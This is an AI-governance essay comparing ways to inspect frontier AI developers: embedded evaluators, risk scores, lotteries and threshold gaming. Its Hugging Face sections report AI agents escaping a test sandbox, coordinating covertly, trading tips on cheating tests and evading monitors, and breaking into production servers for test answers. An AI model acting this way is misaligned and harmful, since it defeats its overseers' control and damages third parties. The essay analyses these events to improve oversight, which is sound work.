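Brundage and colleagues also want audits to stay current. Auditors would assess slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, at intervals and again after a major release or serious incident, while software would track fast changes continuously. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Bank supervisors use similar layers, but here private auditors would do the work. Rules would prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a public-interest body would audit the auditors. Several contributors work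 for organisations that evaluate AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the profession's growth.

Auditors also need a standard to check developers against. Bank supervisors have standard measures of how much a bank could lose on a bad day, and nuclear regulators estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods of this kind for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Developers rarely make standardised claims that anyone could verify, and good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them.

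Supporters of supervision argue that where nobody can write precise rules, a supervisor who knows the firm and can ask anything is more useful than an inspector with a checklist. But bank supervisors get candid answers partly by keeping them secret, while Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards at all. A regulator could publish its methods and the reasons for its conclusions while withholding trade secrets, though Anthropic's redactions suggest that developers would dispute what counts as a trade secret.

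### California's bills of December 2026

California may become the first American state to put evaluators of its own choosing inside developers. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. According to her summary, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to every large frontier developer.

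Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at immediate risk. The state's emergency services office could issue emergency orders. Bauer-Kahan argues that SB 53 leaves it unclear whether developers had to report even the attack on Hugging Face, so the public knows about the recent incidents mostly because companies chose to disclose them.

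The second bill, SB 27, would go further by slowing development itself. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it the same day with Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose department co-sponsors both bills. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes it as an attempt to slow AI down and better manage its risks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists its main tools as a limit on the share of computing power developers may spend on AI research, a delay before they can use new models for that research, and possibly a cap on how fast capabilities may grow. A state could hardly enforce such limits with yearly visits, since a developer could switch its computers to other work on the day of a visit. Amodei gave the same reason for embedding evaluators, which he called the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

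Neither bill is law, and legislators may change both. The new legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The table compares AB 1 with arrangements that exist or that a law already requires.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluators | Can the developer end it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
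| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Began in October |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Presumably | Announced in November |
| Yearly audit in Illinois | The developer | No, though it can presumably change auditors | Starts in 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators under California's AB 1 | The state | No | Bill introduced on 7 December |
| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | The NRC | No | Long established |

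If AB 1 passes and the state assigns private evaluators, the people doing the work could be the same as now, but they would answer to someone else.

### Companies or models

Permanent supervision needs a clear rule for which firms it covers, because a covered firm gets a team of inspectors and other firms may get nothing. Current laws base coverage mainly on the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should instead base it on the company, for example on its total yearly spending on AI research or computing power. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

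Supporters of constant monitoring object to compute thresholds mainly because they think training compute has become a poor sign of capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. It beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations that Californian legislators had just proposed. Such models also perform better when given more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

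The count is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing power used to produce artificial training data, training runs that failed and were restarted, or the learning that a model may one day continue after release. Two states could answer differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered. Officials might then spend their time checking computing totals without improving safety.

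Another reason to supervise companies rather than models is that many of the things worth watching, such as whether an employee could sabotage a safety system or leak a new training method, are not properties of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue only that whatever rules exist should apply to the firm. They take no position on how strict those rules should be, and their proposal would fit light reporting duties as well as resident supervisors.

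AB 1 partly follows this approach. Its strongest duties, including those concerning the evaluators, would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. That would cover well-funded young companies that escape the heavier duties of SB 53 because they have little revenue. But the bill keeps a compute threshold for the wider group of frontier developers, and Mowshowitz reports that it would lower that threshold to 10^25 operations.

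A spending threshold has weaknesses too. Lawyers would argue about what counts as frontier research, and a firm that cheaply copied the abilities of someone else's model might spend far less than $100 million. A fixed threshold would also cover more firms as the industry grew. Still, auditors already check company accounts, so spending is easier to verify than a count of operations.

### Supervisors who grow close to the firm

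The objection that applies most strongly to permanent teams is capture, in which officials come to serve the firm they oversee. Some hope for a job there, while others spend years among its staff and adopt their view of what is normal. The supervisor's discretion makes this worse, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a supervisor let something pass out of good judgment or out of friendliness to the firm, and secrecy about the firm's data hides the evidence they would need to judge.

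AI looks especially vulnerable. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them know one another, as METR's disclosure about its staff illustrates. Developers can also offer far higher salaries than a government can.

Wills collects several remedies that banking regulators have tried. Supervisors can rotate between firms at least every five years, wait several years before taking a job at a firm they oversaw, and submit their findings to colleagues for review. Several agencies can watch the same firm, so that it would have to win over all of them. An AI inspectorate would probably need to rotate people sooner, since ChatGPT is less than five years old. But each rotation loses some of the knowledge of the firm that justified a dedicated team.

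Supervisors can also see a problem and still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not pushed hard enough for repairs. The bank was below the group of eight that got the fullest supervision, so its failure is weaker evidence against supervision at that level. But it does show that regular contact and many warnings are not enough unless someone is willing to force repairs.

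Defenders of continuous monitoring answer that other inspectors face the same difficulties with less information. This is a good reply to the worry about evasion, since a firm can hide things more easily from a visitor than from a resident team. It doesn't answer the worry about capture, because an inspector chosen by lot who visits for a week has little time to form close ties with the firm's staff.

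A team that studies only one firm can also miss a weakness that several share. Critics made this complaint about bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, and regulators responded with more sector-wide reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar effort in AI, a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their operators' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, but METR needed the companies' approval for what it disclosed. A public authority could ask for the same comparison without giving companies that control.

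### The cost, and the firms just below the line

At the Federal Reserve's staffing level, six frontier developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors, roughly three times the 36 people in the AI Office's unit. Developers could pay for them through fees, as supervised banks normally do. If a supervisor cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), a team of 20 would cost $5 million. That is 0.05 percent of a $10 billion annual research budget, but it would be 5 percent for a developer that had just crossed AB 1's $100 million line, so smaller developers would need smaller teams or lower fees.

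Specialists are probably harder to find than money. An inspectorate that hired 120 of them would compete for staff with the firms it supervised and with existing evaluators. EconoTimes gives no figure for the shortage, but it reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said access is not enough without expertise suited to the systems and tests that others can repeat.

Without new staff, permanent teams would take inspectors away from other firms. The invented inspectorate has 40 staff, enough for ten inspections a year at four people each. If it put six people in each frontier developer, it would have four left, enough for one inspection a year among the other 34 firms. Each of those firms could then expect a visit every 34 years instead of every eight and a half.

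On the earlier assumptions, if the inspectorate watched every frontier developer all the time, it would prevent about 30 units of expected harm a year instead of 31, because one more inspection outside the frontier prevents only 0.25 units. It would also find problems at the frontier sooner. This conclusion depends on the guess that a dangerous practice does 20 times as much harm at a frontier developer as elsewhere, and it gets weaker as smaller firms learn to reproduce frontier abilities at lower cost.

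Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and its supervision did not keep pace. An AI developer could likewise outgrow its supervision, moving from the middle of the field to the frontier with one training run. A regulator could deal with this by assigning one or two people to each developer approaching the threshold, long before it qualifies for a full team. The regulator would still need some way to choose among the firms further down, some of which may be staying below the threshold on purpose.

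## Can anything visible before an incident pick out a dangerous developer?

Inspectors who rank firms by score, or who follow up unusual answers in a sweep, assume that dangerous firms look different from safe ones before anything goes wrong. If that is false, inspectors can still prioritise the developers with the most powerful models, which could do the most harm, but they can't tell which of those developers are careless. Supporters of lotteries and of permanent teams both doubt that an outsider can see the difference.

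A bank can predict which borrowers will default because it has records of how thousands of past loans ended. An AI inspectorate has only a few dozen firms and almost no disasters to learn from. Its findings are also skewed, because they cover only the firms it chose to inspect. Suppose inspectors suspect developers that have lost many safety staff, visit only those, and find faults at half of them. They can't tell from this whether departures are a good warning sign, because they haven't inspected developers whose staff stayed, and half of those might have faults too.

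### How many false alarms a useful score can afford

Suppose a score flags 80 percent of dangerous firms and mistakenly flags 20 percent of safe ones (both rates are invented). In the invented jurisdiction, where 2 of 40 firms are dangerous, it would flag an average of 1.6 dangerous firms and 7.6 safe ones, so only about 17 percent of the flagged firms would be dangerous.

Inspectors find more dangerous firms with this score than by lottery, even though five out of six of its alarms are false. The inspectorate can make ten visits, which is enough to check every flagged firm, so it finds 1.6 of the two dangerous firms on average, rather than the 0.5 it would find by lottery. A flagged firm has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 5 percent for a firm drawn by lot.

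The table shows what happens if the score flags fewer dangerous firms but still flags 20 percent of safe ones. Inspectors visit all flagged firms and assign any remaining visits at random.

| Share of dangerous firms flagged | Firms flagged | Share of flagged firms that are dangerous | Dangerous firms found in ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 9.2 | 17 percent | 1.6 |
| 50 percent | 8.6 | 12 percent | 1.0 |
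| 20 percent | 8.0 | 5 percent | 0.5 |
| 10 percent | 7.8 | 3 percent | 0.3 |

At 20 percent, the score flags dangerous and safe firms equally often, so it works no better than choosing firms at random and costs more. Below 20 percent, it does worse than random choice because it flags safe firms more often than dangerous ones.

False alarms become a problem once there are more of them than inspectors can check. If the 80 percent score wrongly flagged 40 percent of safe firms, inspectors would have about 17 flagged firms and only ten visits, and they would find fewer than one dangerous firm a year. False alarms would also do more harm if being flagged had other consequences, for example if the inspectorate published the flag and investors reacted.

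The inspectorate would have great difficulty learning which row of the table it was in. Suppose it somehow discovered both dangerous firms and found that the score had flagged exactly one of them. That result has a 32 percent chance of occurring whether the score catches 80 percent of dangerous firms or only 20 percent, so it would not help the inspectors tell which of the two scores they had.

### Better predictions for American workplaces

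The strongest evidence that prediction can work comes from OSHA. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studies an earlier version of the agency's Site-Specific Targeting programme, using the target lists for 2001 to 2010. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. For most local offices, software then chose at random which of these workplaces to inspect, as it does in the current programme.

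That draw gave the researchers a fair comparison. In the online appendix, Johnson and colleagues count 6,977 cases in which the software assigned a workplace to inspection and 9,164 in which it did not assign a workplace on the same kind of list. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent drop.

The three researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many serious injuries each workplace would have and how many of them an inspection would prevent. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. A model built only on the lists for 2001 to 2006 gave similar benefits on the later lists, so OSHA could have made these predictions at the time.

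OSHA's own method already used past injuries, and every workplace on its lists was dangerous by ordinary standards. The primary list averaged 12.8 DART cases per 100 full-time employees, against 2.3 across the private sector. The gain therefore came from telling bad workplaces apart from worse ones, which is the task an AI inspectorate would face among frontier developers. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is among the most hazardous today, or that a visit there will do the most good.

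The method needs far more data than inspectors could collect on AI developers. It used 16,141 cases, with injury counts for most of them. An inspectorate that examined all 40 invented developers every year would need about 400 years to collect that many cases. The method also depended on random inspections.

### Inspectors' own judgement in Gujarat

Inspectors may know things that no dataset contains. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. It chose visits to the other plants as it normally did.

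The plants with twice as many inspections complied only slightly better. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most could get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's own choices reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

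Part of the reason is that the regulator mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues found this in a 2014 working paper of the same title, which draws on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator. Random visits reached fewer extreme polluters, so the average extra visit cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. A regulator that also punished moderate violations might have got more out of its random visits.

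This is the best evidence against a pure lottery, and the regulator got this result with poor information. The economists conclude that better monitoring of pollution would have cut emissions further. But a pollution inspector can see smoke and smell a drain, and returns to the same plants for years. The AI Office has no such history with most developers. Its staff's judgement may become a good guide after several rounds of inspections, if some of them are at firms the staff don't suspect.

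### A hospital score that failed

England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), had much better data than an AI inspectorate would have, and its risk score still failed. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, which combined about 150 indicators for each NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals). The indicators included death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and whistleblower reports. A trust got 0, 1 or 2 points on each indicator, and its risk score was its total as a percentage of the worst possible total.

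The CQC had promised to inspect every trust whatever its score, so outsiders could check the predictions. *Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections that large expert teams carried out between 2013 and 2015.

| Score before the inspection | Inspectors rated the trust poorly | Inspectors rated the trust well | Share rated poorly |
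|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (top three of six bands) | 39 | 11 | 78 percent |
| Low risk (bottom three bands) | 43 | 10 | 81 percent |

Trusts with low-risk scores did slightly worse than those with high-risk scores. The predictions were right in 47.6 percent of cases, whereas guessing that every trust was poor would have been right in 80 percent.

The score did a little better at finding the very worst trusts. The 27 in the highest band included 6 of the 13 that inspectors rated "Inadequate", while a random 27 would have included three to four on average. A score that accurate would find 0.9 dangerous firms a year in the invented jurisdiction, almost twice as many as a lottery. But the difference could easily be luck, and the researchers got this result only after trying several ways of dividing the bands. They judge the tool unfit for choosing inspections.

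They can't say why it failed, but they suggest that equal weights may have diluted the good indicators. The arithmetic supports this: with 150 indicators, the most serious possible whistleblower concern adds 2 points out of 300, or 0.7 percent. A trust with that concern and no other problem would have been in the lowest-risk band, which ran up to 2.5 percent. But weights are not a sure remedy. The CQC's previous tool weighted its indicators, and *Wisdom of patients*, a later study of hospital ratings, notes that it was heavily criticized for being complex and for using poor and out-of-date information.

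Griffiths and colleagues also suspect that a trust-wide figure hides a single bad hospital or ward. A score for a whole AI developer could likewise hide one badly isolated test environment.

They add that targeting could not have helped much anyway, because inspectors rated about four in five trusts poorly. They suggest visiting every trust in turn or choosing at random. Ranking leading AI developers may also add little if most of them share a weakness, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hacked real systems during tests.

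### What outsiders could have seen before July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the most relevant test for AI, though it is a single case judged in hindsight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got around the controls, left messages for one another on an internal server and pooled what they learned. Between 10 and 13 July, some of them used these discoveries to enter Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents mainly responsible ran on a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and did not intend to release.

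No public authority could inspect a frontier developer at the time, so the test is whether an inspectorate with full powers would have chosen OpenAI in June or early July.

The most prominent public ranking would have sent inspectors to other companies first. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, grades nine companies in six areas with the help of outside experts. It came out on 7 July, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI came second with a C, and led in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its varied outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, so an inspector with time for three visits who started with the worst grades would have gone to those companies.

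The Institute designed the index to put public pressure on companies, not to choose inspections. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Still, an inspectorate without inside access would have to use many of the same facts. The break-in also happened during testing, which the reviewers had praised OpenAI for. Running many tests of dangerous abilities is good practice, but each test gives a badly isolated agent another chance to get out.

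The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. An inspector who treated such changes as a warning would have flagged all four, and three of them disclosed hacking incidents that summer. But these companies also build some of the most capable models, so ranking developers by capability might have picked out much the same group.

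METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covered the same four companies. METR had concluded that AI agents inside them plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing. Inspectors who read the report in June would have known what to look for, but not which of the four companies to visit.

The documents that developers publish would have helped less. A system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results, normally appears when the model is released, and the model behind the break-in had no release date. After the attack, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called for more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and not only into tests before release, Fortune (2026) reported.

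Incident reports could have filled the gap, but the law hardly required any. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that these duties apply once a model is on the market, and the internal model never was.

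One public sign did point to OpenAI in particular. Starting in May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers, where they traded tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the public heard nothing until September, when Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported the work of researchers who had come across the edits in late August. OpenAI said this activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, but it was the same kind of behaviour and had been publicly visible for weeks before the attack.

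### What only access to OpenAI would have shown

The clearest warnings were inside the company. The table, based on OpenAI's account and Axios, lists the warnings that came before the agents entered Hugging Face.

| Date | Warning | Who at OpenAI knew | How an inspector could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | During training, agents tried more and more often to probe and get around their restrictions | Probably nobody until the later investigation | By analysing training records with better monitoring tools than OpenAI was using |
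| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team | By asking staff what had surprised them recently |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff, who let the test continue | By reading the log of alerts |
| 4 and 5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident | The security team | By reading the log of incidents |
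| Until after the break-in | OpenAI's monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on these tests | Presumably the teams that ran the tests | By asking for a list of what the monitors covered |

An inspector could have found most of these with ordinary requests. The last one was a gap that existed before any agent misbehaved, so finding it did not require an incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

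The dates give supporters of permanent teams a fair argument. The first unauthorised internet access came on 26 May, a little over six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and a permanent team would have been there for that whole period. A single yearly visit on a random date would have had about a 12 percent chance of falling within it, so choosing the right company would probably not have been enough. If a lottery had chosen one firm in four each year, the chance would have been 3 percent.

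Inspectors would still have had to recognise what they were seeing. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the 27 June alert and decided the test could continue. The team that saw the message board in May did not convey its significance to the people who handled the 5 July incident.

The evidence for May also comes from OpenAI alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered events from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. There may have been earlier warnings that no outsider has looked for.

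### Which signs deserve weight

An indicator is useful to the extent that it appears more often at dangerous firms than at safe ones. In the invented example, the 80 percent score flags dangerous firms four times as often as safe ones, so a flag raises a firm's chance of being dangerous from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 6. Nobody has measured this ratio for any of the proposed indicators for AI developers, so any weights given to these indicators rest on judgement and a few cases.

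Capability deserves the most weight in deciding which group of firms to inspect, and the measure should include models that a developer uses only in-house. It would have put OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the list in June, but it does little to show which frontier developer is careless. Published frameworks and outside grades deserve less weight, and inspectors should not skip a developer because it has a good grade.

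Of the signs visible before an incident, near misses come closest to identifying a dangerous developer. If OpenAI had been required to report the unauthorised internet access of late May, a regulator could have known about the problem more than a month before the attack. But nobody knows how many other developers saw their agents get around a restriction that spring and had no break-in afterwards. If most of them did, reporting near misses would do little to show which developers are dangerous.

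Inspectors can partly get around this by looking at what a company did after a sighting instead of counting sightings. A count penalises a developer for monitoring its agents well, but the time from the first sighting to a decision by someone with authority to stop the work does not. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the first sighting by staff and 19 July, when the company began stopping the tests. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could ask each developer for its last five reports of unexpected behaviour by a model and trace who read each one, when, and what they decided. A developer with no such reports either has unusually well-behaved models or isn't monitoring them.

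A report from an employee deserves more weight than any other indicator, because few people would risk their jobs without good reason. Suppose, with invented rates, that 5 percent of firms are dangerous, and that insiders report 30 percent of dangerous firms and 2 percent of safe ones. A firm with such a report would then have a 44 percent chance of being dangerous. Inspectors should visit it as a prompted inquiry before they visit any firm chosen by its score. But most dangerous firms would produce no report, so silence should barely lower a firm's score. In this example, it lowers the chance that a firm is dangerous only from 5 to 3.6 percent.

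Insiders may also speak late, or to someone other than a regulator. Four people familiar with OpenAI's inquiry into the break-in told Seetharaman and Satter that attempts to widen it had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation. Those accounts became public in September, seven weeks after the attack. The employees who saw the agents in May might not have thought there was anything to report.

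Some researchers look for warning signs outside safety. In an older comment on OSHA published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a University of Pennsylvania team complained that injury rates led inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", workplaces that complied fully. The team suggested that financial trouble and violations of unrelated rules might be better signs. An AI inspectorate could collect data on both cheaply, but these are hypotheses and deserve little weight until somebody tests them on AI developers.

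Regulators could also search the open internet, as the researchers who found the German wiki did. This takes a few skilled people and no new legal power. A search in June might have turned up thousands of messages from agents with OpenAI in their usernames. The messages would have been a good reason to question the company, though not proof that it was responsible, since anyone can invent a username.

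## How developers could game each method

Gaming means changing what inspectors see, or whether and when they look, without reducing the danger. It doesn't have to involve lying. A developer can stay off the selection list, improve an indicator without improving safety, behave well only while being watched, or prepare for the topic an inspector has announced and neglect the rest. Public authorities have hardly begun to inspect AI developers, so most of the evidence that firms do these things comes from other fields.

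### Staying off the selection list

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and meet other duties, which a firm can legally avoid by staying at 49. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

For AI developers, the equivalent of headcount is training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four techniques that make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute count.

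| Technique | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains a finished model further on selected data | Performance rises measurably once the extra training reaches about 14 percent of the original compute |
| Reusing a model | An existing model helps to train the new one, for example by supplying answers to imitate | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
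| Expanding a model | The developer enlarges a small trained model instead of starting afresh | 20 to 76 percent less training compute |
| More compute for answers | The model gets far more computing power each time it works on a question | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer |

California, New York and Illinois count fine-tuning, so the first technique no longer helps there. The others can make a large difference. Suppose a model would take 3 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch, three times the threshold in those states. A tenfold saving from reusing an older model would bring it to 3 × 10^25, below the state threshold but above the European one, and a hundredfold saving would bring it to 3 × 10^24, below both. The developer would then pay more for every answer. It could not afford this for a chatbot with millions of users, but it might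 for a small number of agents doing research in-house, the use that outsiders see least.

These estimates are rough because the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. But *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing legal thresholds and finds a gap, because none imposes a duty based on the computing power a model uses after training. Inspectors would also struggle to prove that a developer meant to avoid the law, since every developer wants to train models more cheaply anyway.

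A developer can also leave some costs or compute out of its reported total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. According to the paper, that figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model from which V3 learned much. DeepSeek had no threshold to avoid, but a developer that wanted to stay under one could leave out similar costs.

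Companies could also split the work, with one training a model to just below the threshold and a partner continuing from there. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. They would normally leave out the cost of open models, but they suggest counting those that the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it and start counting from zero. The American state laws already add affiliates' revenue together, but companies that cooperate without a contract would be harder to catch.

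Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, because it is difficult to stay below both. Buying data written by people instead of generating it by machine, for example, saves computing power but costs more. They also want itemised accounts that an auditor can check, and updates as often as every quarter. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers don't cut safety spending to stay under a threshold. A developer could exploit this by labelling ordinary training as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in writing.

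Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if lawmakers set the threshold by dangerous abilities instead of compute, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Their sample text for a spending threshold covers firms that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research last year or plan to this year. Without the provision on planned spending, a firm could exceed the threshold and face no duties until the following year.

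All thresholds of this kind work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of computers and models below the threshold are not dangerous (*The Closing Window*, 2026). A developer that spread training over many small sites would undermine the first condition. Regulators could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would intrude on more firms. In the EU, the Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold carries systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

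Evasion of this kind hurts permanent supervision most, because a firm just below the threshold avoids an entire team. Suppose one of the six frontier developers in the invented jurisdiction slipped below it. The inspectorate would have permanent teams of six at the other five and ten people left over, enough for 2.5 inspections a year among the remaining 35 firms. That developer could expect a visit once every 14 years. A lottery among all 40 firms would not reward this evasion, because the developer's chance of a visit would stay at one in four. But if the selection list included only firms above the threshold, the developer would have no chance of a visit under any method.

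### A model that never leaves the laboratory

A developer might also avoid European inspection by not releasing a model. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. According to Recital 25, part of the explanatory text before the articles, this exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The exemption is now in dispute because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during tests.

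Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped from its test environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official disagreed, saying that the Office won't enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

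The Commission's argument would do little to support unprompted inspections even if it succeeded. Under the official's reading, the Office gains its power when an escape occurs, so it could punish a developer for a badly isolated test but couldn't visit beforehand to check the isolation. The broader argument in Stanciuc, about a failure to assess risks during internal research, would also cover the developer's preparations before an escape.

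It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company hasn't released but its staff already use for their work. Pistillo (2025) examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and finds the question open.

The argument against coverage begins with the Act's wording. The Act covers AI *systems* that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. The Act's exclusion of models still in research or prototyping also supports this argument. A recital exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

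The case for coverage is that staff usually use a model as part of a system that also includes software, tools and permissions. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under a recital, once a provider puts such a system into service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. The Commission's guidelines also give use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

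Pistillo finds the second argument more persuasive and reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model built only to study how models work, for example, but not one that helps to build the next product, although the line between the two is blurred. Pistillo accepts that the Act doesn't cover work done before a model goes into internal use. Its coverage of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in might therefore depend on whether OpenAI was already using the model or only testing it.

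Developers could easily get around this reading by describing everyday use as testing, or by keeping an unreleased model away from staff in Europe, since several of Pistillo's arguments depend on use inside the EU. A model can be available internally long before its release, as GPT-4 was at OpenAI for six months. Legislators can close this loophole by naming internal use in the law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, although the state relies on the developers' own accounts of what they found.

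### Better numbers without better safety

OSHA's injury rate comes from employers' own logs, so an employer can lower it by preventing injuries or by not recording them. The rules leave some room for not recording them, because employers normally have to log an injury that needs medical treatment but not one that needs only first aid.

*Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data* (GAO, 2009) reports a survey of doctors and nurses who treat injured workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had pressed them to give too little treatment so that the employer would not have to record the injury. More than half had felt pressure from company officials to play injuries down. OSHA audited the records of only about 250 workplaces a year, out of roughly 130,000 in dangerous industries. The audits usually took place about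 two years after the injuries, and inspectors did not always interview workers.

OSHA then ran a special programme on record-keeping and found violations of the rules at nearly half of the workplaces it inspected (Fagan and Hodgson, 2017, *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses*). Workers said they kept quiet mostly because they feared reprisals or discipline.

Underreporting distorts a ranking more when employers leave out different shares of their injuries. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injury logs of 38 contractors at one large construction site with medical claims. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left out 81 percent of the injuries that belonged in the log, and those with a good one had left out 47 percent. Suppose a careless firm has ten injuries and a careful firm of the same size has four. At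 those rates, the careless firm would record 1.9 and the careful firm 2.1, so the ranking would put the careful firm first for inspection, although its true injury rate is less than half as high. The study covered a single site, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

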